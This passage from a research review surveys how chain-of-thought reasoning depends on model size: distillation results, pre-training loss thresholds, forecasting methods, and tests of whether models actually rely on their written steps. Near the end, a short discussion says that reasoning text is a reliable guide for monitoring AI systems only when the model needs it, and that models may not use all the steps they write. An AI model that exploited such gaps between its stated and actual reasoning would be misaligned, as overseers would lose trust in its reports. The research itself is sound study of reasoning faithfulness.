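Trained students also had trouble extending what they had learned. Magister and colleagues trained their 11B student to join the last letters of two words, then tested it on three and four. It scored 0% on both, as did a copy trained only on answers, while PaLM 540B scored 94.8% and 63.0% when prompted. On the coin-flip task, the students trained on two flips. The student that wrote out its steps scored 86.7% on three flips, against 13.1% for the answer-only copy, but the two were about level on four flips (70.5% and 73.8%). Ho and colleagues warn that the training and test questions in many of these datasets share templates, which makes a student look more capable than it is. When they kept the templates separate, their students could still reason to some extent.

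Cui, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *MIND* that ordinary distillation still makes a 1.5B-parameter student do worse on tasks slightly different from its training problems. Their remedy gives more weight to the solutions the student can currently learn most easily.

### Long chains

The chains in these early experiments were a few sentences long. Since 2025, most distillation has used chains that can run to thousands of words, in which the model checks its work, backtracks and tries other approaches. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which did much to popularise these longer chains, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a large model by reinforcement learning. The model attempted many problems, and training reinforced the attempts that reached correct answers. DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller models on the large model's output. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that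 DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples to train models with 1.5B to 32B parameters, based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

The results were far better than any from 2022. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports that the 1.5B student scored 81.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than GSM8K, and 40.0% on AIME, a hard high-school contest. A Qwen2.5 model of the same size, trained on a small curated set of long chains, scored 42.6% and 6.7%. The two students differ in more than the amount of data, and neither has a counterpart trained on answers alone, so the scores show what a small model can achieve but not how much the written reasoning contributed.

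Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found that small models can learn less from long chains than from short ones. They trained ten students on 7,500 MATH problems, once with long chains and once with short ones, and averaged each student's scores on five math tests. All five students of 3B or less did better with short chains. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, scored 34.2% with short chains and 27.0% with long ones. All five students of 7B or more did better with long chains, and at 32B the advantage was 13.7 points. The 3B Qwen model did better with a mixture of one long chain to four short ones than with either kind alone. The experiment does not show that small models are better off without steps, because the researchers trained no students on answers alone.

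Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, varied the amount of training instead. They fine-tuned nine models on between 8,000 and 220,000 long chains written by DeepSeek-R1. After 8,000 chains, accuracy fell across all the model families. Gemma 1B dropped from 24% to about 6%, and even Qwen2.5-14B dropped from 50% to 45%. With more chains, most models recovered, and the larger ones recovered sooner. The 14B model was well above its starting point after 16,000 chains, and the 1.5B model was slightly above its own after 32,000. The two weakest models had still not recovered after 220,000 chains. Qwen2.5-0.5B had fallen from 14% to 11%, and Gemma 1B from 24% to 15%.

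They attribute the losses to models picking up the style of long reasoning before the substance. After training on 8,000 chains, the share of Qwen answers containing self-checking phrases rose from under 5% to about 75%. The answers also became much longer, and every extra step is another chance to make a mistake. On a separate test of plain arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B's answers grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600, while its accuracy dropped by 30%. The study compares each model with itself before fine-tuning, when it could already write shorter solutions, so the losses are again relative to a different way of reasoning.

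In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) came closest to a proper control with modern models. They had one teacher model, Qwen3-235B, answer every question twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off, and trained separate student models on the two sets of answers. The table gives the students' average scores on math problems with open-ended answers, after training on 1.3 million general examples or 300,000 math examples.

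| Student | General data, ordinary replies (%) | General data, long reasoning (%) | Math data, ordinary replies (%) | Math data, long reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 17.7 | 22.4 | 14.5 | 9.2 |
| 1.5B | 24.1 | 43.7 | 36.5 | 39.7 |
| 3B | 39.9 | 55.4 | 45.5 | 57.5 |
| 7B | 45.0 | 66.3 | 59.6 | 73.6 |
| 14B | 53.6 | 74.7 | 66.3 | 81.3 |

In Boizard and colleagues' study, 1.5B and 3B student models gained from long reasoning, which seems to contradict Li, Yue and colleagues. The amount of training probably explains the difference. Li, Yue and colleagues used 7,500 problems, which is in the range where Luo and colleagues found the largest losses, while Boizard and colleagues used at least forty times as many examples. The result for the 0.5B student is less clear, since it improved after general training but got worse after math training.

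The ordinary replies can still include some working, even though the model's reasoning mode is off, so the comparison may understate the value of writing any steps at all. But long reasoning takes a lot of computation. The 7B student trained on ordinary replies did about as well as the 1.5B student trained on long reasoning (45.0% and 43.7%), and it took less computation to train.

The size at which long chains begin to help also varies between models. *What properties of reasoning supervision are associated with improved downstream model quality?* (2026) reports that training on a lengthy set of Polish reasoning examples caused an 8B model to lose much of its existing knowledge but clearly improved an 11B model. The two models come from different families, so the extra 3B parameters may explain little of the difference.

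### What distillation refutes

The experiments with answer-only controls refute the claim that models under 10B parameters cannot gain from reasoning in steps. A 6B model gained from it in 2021, before the claim about prompting was published, and a 1.3B model did in 2023. The experiments also count against Wei's explanation that small models cannot sustain a long chain without it becoming muddled. Fine-tuning fixed much of this without adding parameters, although a similar problem persists in the smallest models when the chains are long.

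The claim about prompting still holds. Before training, the OPT and GPT-3 students did badly with chain-of-thought prompts, much as the 2022 paper would predict. Ho and colleagues say that their success "does not disprove this emergence", because it depends on fine-tuning. A large model could also apply the method to a new kind of problem after seeing a few examples, whereas the early students needed thousands and often improved only on problems like those in their training data.

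Small models can learn to benefit from written steps without a large teacher, although a teacher helps considerably. In most of these studies a large model wrote the reasoning, so they cannot show that small models would have found it by themselves. But Cobbe and colleagues used solutions written by people, and a simple algorithm generated the scratchpads for addition. When Magister and colleagues trained their 11B student on GSM8K's human-written solutions, it scored 19.94%, only two points less than with PaLM's. DeepSeek also trained a 7B model by reinforcement learning, without any teacher's reasoning, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that it reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME. Distillation worked better in DeepSeek's own comparisons.

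## What the threshold depends on besides parameter count

Fine-tuning lets much smaller models benefit from written steps without adding parameters, so parameter count cannot fully explain the 2022 threshold. Wei and colleagues acknowledged this in their paper on emergence, citing 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA 137B and GPT-3 175B performed near chance, while PaLM 62B did better with fewer parameters and less training computation. They suggested that PaLM may have benefited from having more code and multilingual text in its training data, or from splitting numbers into single digits. Nobody had tested these differences separately because doing so would have been too expensive.

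"Scale" in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" can mean parameters, training computation or the amount of training text. Within most model families of the time, every model trained on the same text, so computation rose in proportion to parameters and the choice of measure made little difference. The choice matters more when comparing families. DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as its earlier model Gopher (70B against 280B) but took about the same computation to train. The paper lists each as the first model in its family to do well on certain groups of MMLU subjects, so Chinchilla's threshold is a quarter of Gopher's in parameters but about the same in computation.

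### Thresholds in pre-training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, proposed measuring scale by pre-training loss, a model's average error at predicting the next token of its training text. Loss falls when a model has more parameters or trains on more text. Their 1.5B, 6B and 32B models, whose exam scores still jumped under continuous metrics, had nearly the same design and each trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens from the same mixture of text. They tested copies of each model saved during training. Models of different sizes scored about the same on all twelve tests when their loss was equal, but their scores differed on most tests when they had instead used equal amounts of training computation.

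On GSM8K, with chain-of-thought prompts, models of all three sizes did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, then gradually improved. The threshold was about the same on MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, of 300M to 6B parameters, on at most 500 billion tokens each, and none did much better than guessing on GSM8K. The 6B models in this group were trained on at most 250 billion tokens, a twelfth of the number used for the 6B model in the main experiment.

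They also explained how a threshold in loss can look like a threshold in size. With a fixed amount of training text, loss depends on the number of parameters N roughly as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)ᵅ,

where N₀ and α are positive constants and L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became. If an ability needs a loss below η, the smallest model that can have it has N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α) parameters. More training text lowers L∞ and therefore the required size. If α were 1/3, for example, doubling the gap between η and L∞ would cut the required size to an eighth. But text is never fully predictable, so L∞ has a floor, and some minimum size remains however much text a model trains on.

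This explains how the threshold could move to smaller models, but Du and colleagues tested GSM8K only with chain-of-thought prompts, so their experiment does not show where those prompts begin to outperform direct answers. They also did not check GSM8K with a continuous metric. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their text and tokenizer, so nobody can use it to place LaMDA or PaLM on the same scale.

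Loss also doesn't capture everything about the training data. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues compared two series of OpenLLaMA models that differ only in their training text. To make the losses comparable, they measured both series on the same separate collection of web pages. The second series began to score above chance on MMLU and CSQA at a higher loss than the first, which suggests its training text was better for those tests.

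### Forecasts from weaker models

Snell and colleagues tried to predict when models would start to beat random guessing on a test, using only models that still scored at chance. Fine-tuning lets weaker models pass this threshold, and more fine-tuning examples lower it further. They measured how the threshold shifted with the number of examples, then extrapolated to estimate where it would be without fine-tuning.

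1. They fine-tuned partly trained copies of a 3B OpenLLaMA model on different amounts of data for each test.
2. For each amount of data D, they found the pre-training loss E at which accuracy began to rise.
3. They fitted the curve E(D) = k(log D)ᵅ + C, where k, α and C are constants.
4. They extended the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the point for a model without fine-tuning.

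When checked against 7B and 13B models, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value on all four tests, including GSM8K. The method worked up to 3.9 times ahead in training computation on GSM8K and 4.3 times on MMLU, but only about twice ahead on the other two. The paper contrasts this with forecasts 1,000 times ahead for abilities that models already have to some degree. The GSM8K forecast was for when accuracy would start to rise, not when chain-of-thought prompting would begin to beat direct answers.

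The second attempt did forecast the chain-of-thought gain. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) compared 77 existing models from 21 families instead of training new ones. They found that three combined scores account for about 97% of the variation in the models' results on standard tests. Within a family, the main combined score rises steadily with the logarithm of training computation.

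From these scores they fitted two S-shaped curves for GSM8K accuracy, one for prompts with bare answers and one for prompts with eight worked examples, as in the 2022 experiments. The vertical distance between the curves is the chain-of-thought gain. They left GSM8K out of the combined scores, fitted the curves to the 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama 2 7B, and tested them on the other 30. Both curves closely predicted the stronger models' GSM8K accuracy, while forecasts from parameter count or computation were less reliable.

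This is good evidence that the gain can be predicted. It is weaker evidence about the crossover, because some of the 47 models may already have been past it. The forecast also requires a model's scores on other tests, so predicting the gain for a model that does not exist yet requires first extrapolating those scores from compute.

In the fitted curves, scores on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and HumanEval, which tests programming, were more closely tied to accuracy with chain-of-thought prompts than to accuracy with direct answers. Better everyday common sense did not necessarily increase the gain from chain-of-thought prompting. The link with programming is consistent with the large gains of OpenAI's code-trained models in 2022, but a correlation across existing models cannot show that training on code causes the gain.

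### Recent small models with and without written steps

Models under 10B parameters are now much more accurate on grade-school math when they write out steps. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested three instruction-tuned models with a chain-of-thought prompt and with an instruction to answer directly. A 32-token limit on most direct answers left little room for intermediate steps. The table gives accuracy without steps, then with them.

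| Test | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Qwen2.5-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

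In 2022, chain-of-thought prompting did not improve PaLM 8B's score on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-7B beats PaLM 540B on that test both with and without chain-of-thought. Chain-of-thought also improves the 7B model's score more than the 32B model's, the reverse of the 2022 pattern, because the 32B model is better at answering directly and neither model has much room to improve above 90%.

Kurtulush attributes the difference between tests to how many sequential operations each one requires. A model can do only a limited amount of sequential computation before each token, so it has to write out the intermediate steps of a long calculation. Within a test, accuracy on direct answers fell as problems required more sequential operations, while accuracy with written steps stayed roughly level. Most MMLU and ARC questions require recalling a fact and take few steps. The models may also have seen some of those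 questions in training, which would raise their direct-answer scores and hide a gain from written steps.

The loss on HumanEval, 47 of 164 problems, is too large to be chance, but it is harder to interpret. The 7B model beat the 32B model by 12 points when answering directly, which suggests that the scores depended on the answer format or the length limit as well as on programming skill. Direct answers on HumanEval also had a limit of 256 tokens, because a program cannot fit in 32, so the comparison is less clean than on the other tests.

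Other measurements show the same broad pattern. *Token Signature* (2025) tested four instruction-tuned models of 3B to 8B with worked examples in the prompt, which is closer to the original method. With chain of thought, the models gained 41 to 67 points on GSM8K and 43 to 72 on MultiArith, but changed by only −2 to +4 on ARC-Challenge. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) reports that chain of thought raised the average score over 25 tasks from 46% to 69% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 77% for Qwen2.5-7B, though it lowered scores on some tasks. The smallest model with a clear gain on GSM8K is Llama 3.2 1B. *FOR-Prompting* (2025) reports that it reached 23% with chain of thought, more than double its score when answering directly.

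For that model, chain-of-thought prompting therefore begins to help on GSM8K at or below 1B parameters, a hundredth of the 2022 figure. The threshold is higher on harder problems. On the 24-swap problems in Xin's box-swapping test, where direct answers were no better than guessing (4.2%), the size at which written steps began to help varied between model families and with training.

| Models | Largest size still near guessing, with steps | Next size up, with steps |
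|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, fully trained | 0.6B (2.7%) | 1.7B (44.7%) |
| Qwen3, base | 1.7B (3.0%) | 4B (84.0%) |
| Gemma 3, instruction-tuned | 1B (3.7%) | 4B (30.0%) |
| Llama 3, instruction-tuned | 3B (1.0%) | 8B (42.0%) |

A base model has only been pre-trained. The two Qwen3 rows show that later training can move the crossover without changing the model's size, though it made little difference at 4B.

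These models have few parameters, but they took a lot of computation to train. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, and every Qwen3 model trained on 36 trillion tokens. Qwen3-1.7B therefore took about 3.7 × 10²³ operations, more than the emergence paper lists for PaLM 62B (2.9 × 10²³). That paper's threshold of 10²³ operations for chain-of-thought prompting has held up much better than the threshold of 100B parameters, but it is not reliable either. Qwen3-0.6B took about 1.3 × 10²³ operations and still failed the 24-swap problems. Llama 3.2 3B also failed them, and OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that trained on about 4 trillion tokens, often lost track of the boxes even on shorter problems.

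### How far these models test the 2022 claim

The original claim was about prompting models that had no special training in reasoning. Today's small models have usually seen many worked solutions during or after pre-training. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives fine-tuning for chain of thought as one reason the required size is shrinking. When such a model does well with a chain-of-thought prompt, it may be using a method it learned in training rather than learning one from the few examples in the prompt. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work showing that training on the tasks in a test distorts comparisons between older and newer models.

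Results for Llama 3.1 8B show how much instruction tuning matters. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the base and instruction-tuned versions with the worked examples from the 2022 experiments. The base version scored 26.8% on GSM8K and the tuned version 77.0%. Both have the same number of parameters, so size doesn't explain the 50.2-point difference, which is most of the tuned version's score. But the base version also scored far above PaLM 8B's 4.1% with chain of thought, and close to PaLM 62B's 29.9%. The base version probably gains from the examples too, since even the tuned version scored only 13.8% when answering directly in Kurtulush's test, but Yang and colleagues did not test the base version without steps.

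They also replaced the short solutions in the examples with long ones written by a reasoning model, which raised the base version's score from 26.8% to 45.7% with no further training. Long examples from a different reasoning model lowered the tuned version's score from 77.0% to 62.0%. Some of what looks like a limit of small models may therefore be a poor match between the model and the examples, which the 2022 experiments did not explore for their 8B models.

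The base Qwen3 models in Xin's test are probably the fairest current evidence on prompting alone. They were only pre-trained, and an artificial puzzle with a fixed format is less likely than a school math problem to appear in their training text. With three worked examples, the 4B base model solved 84% of the 24-swap problems. Its pre-training text may still have contained plenty of other step-by-step reasoning. A clean repeat of the 2022 experiment would need a small model trained on modern amounts of text with the worked solutions removed.

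Despite these results, writers in 2026 still repeat the old figure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) says that chain of thought typically requires at least 100B parameters, and *LLM2IR* (Yang, 2026), a master's thesis, also puts the ability above 100B. *The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) says that smaller models cannot do such reasoning "regardless of prompting strategy", yet it analyses chains of thought from an 8B model.

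### Models that reason without being asked

Some models now gain little from a chain-of-thought prompt because they write out steps anyway. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that asking ordinary models to think step by step improved their performance modestly on average but made their answers more variable. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, gained only marginally and took 20% to 80% longer.

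Worked examples also help much less than they used to. *GSM-SEM* (2026) reports that nine models averaged 89.57% on a sample of GSM8K with eight worked examples and 89.86% with none. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), a study of models from 0.5B to 72B parameters, reports that a plain instruction to reason step by step can work better than examples.

Despite these results, the reasoning steps themselves still add more than 50 points on math in Kurtulush's comparison. In 2022, a prompt without worked reasoning usually produced a bare answer, so adding reasoning to the prompt also added it to the output. A modern model often writes out its reasoning with either prompt, so comparing the two prompts measures the small effect of asking for the steps rather than the effect of the steps themselves.

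Chain-of-thought prompting can also help less when a model already answers well without it. Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that PaLM 540B gained little on the one- and two-step problems in MAWPS, where it already scored 90% or more by answering directly.

### Size and reliance on the written steps

A model may score higher with written steps without using them. Xin tested this by tampering with the steps in the box-swapping task. The prompt included the start of a solution with one wrong but possible arrangement of the letters, and the model continued from there. If its later steps and answer followed from the false arrangement, the model was relying on the text.

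Larger models followed the false step more often in all three families. Qwen3-0.6B followed it 18% of the time, the 1.7B model 85% and the 14B model almost always. Gemma 3 went from 27% at 1B to 98% at 12B, and Llama 3 from 7% at 1B to 73% at 8B. No model went back to the correct sequence more than 6% of the time.

Across all 25 models, reliance on the steps had a correlation of 0.99 with their accuracy. Some of this is unavoidable, since a model that cannot keep track of the boxes cannot follow a false arrangement correctly either. Xin therefore measured reliance separately on problems where the model's own unedited steps had been right up to that point. Reliance still rose with size, from 44% in Qwen3-0.6B to almost 100% in the 14B model. Small models may gain less from a chain of thought partly because they make less use of their correct steps.

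Earlier work by Lanham and others, which Xin discusses, found the opposite on many ordinary tasks, where larger models often depended less on their written reasoning. The two findings are compatible if larger models can solve more of those tasks without written reasoning. Even in Xin's test, direct accuracy on problems with only two swaps rose from 9% at 0.6B to 58% at 14B. This matters for monitoring AI systems by reading their reasoning, because the text is a better guide to how a model reached its answer when the model could not have answered without it.

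A model may not need all the steps it writes, even when writing them raises its accuracy. Mehrafarin and Konstas changed the internal state of Llama 3.1 8B once, just before it began a direct answer. Its average accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, above the 69% it reached with a chain of thought, and it wrote a tenth as much. They found a separate change for each question by checking which internal states led to the correct answer, so the method is not practical for new questions. But the result suggests that for many of these tasks, an 8B model can reach the answer with far less writing than it normally does.
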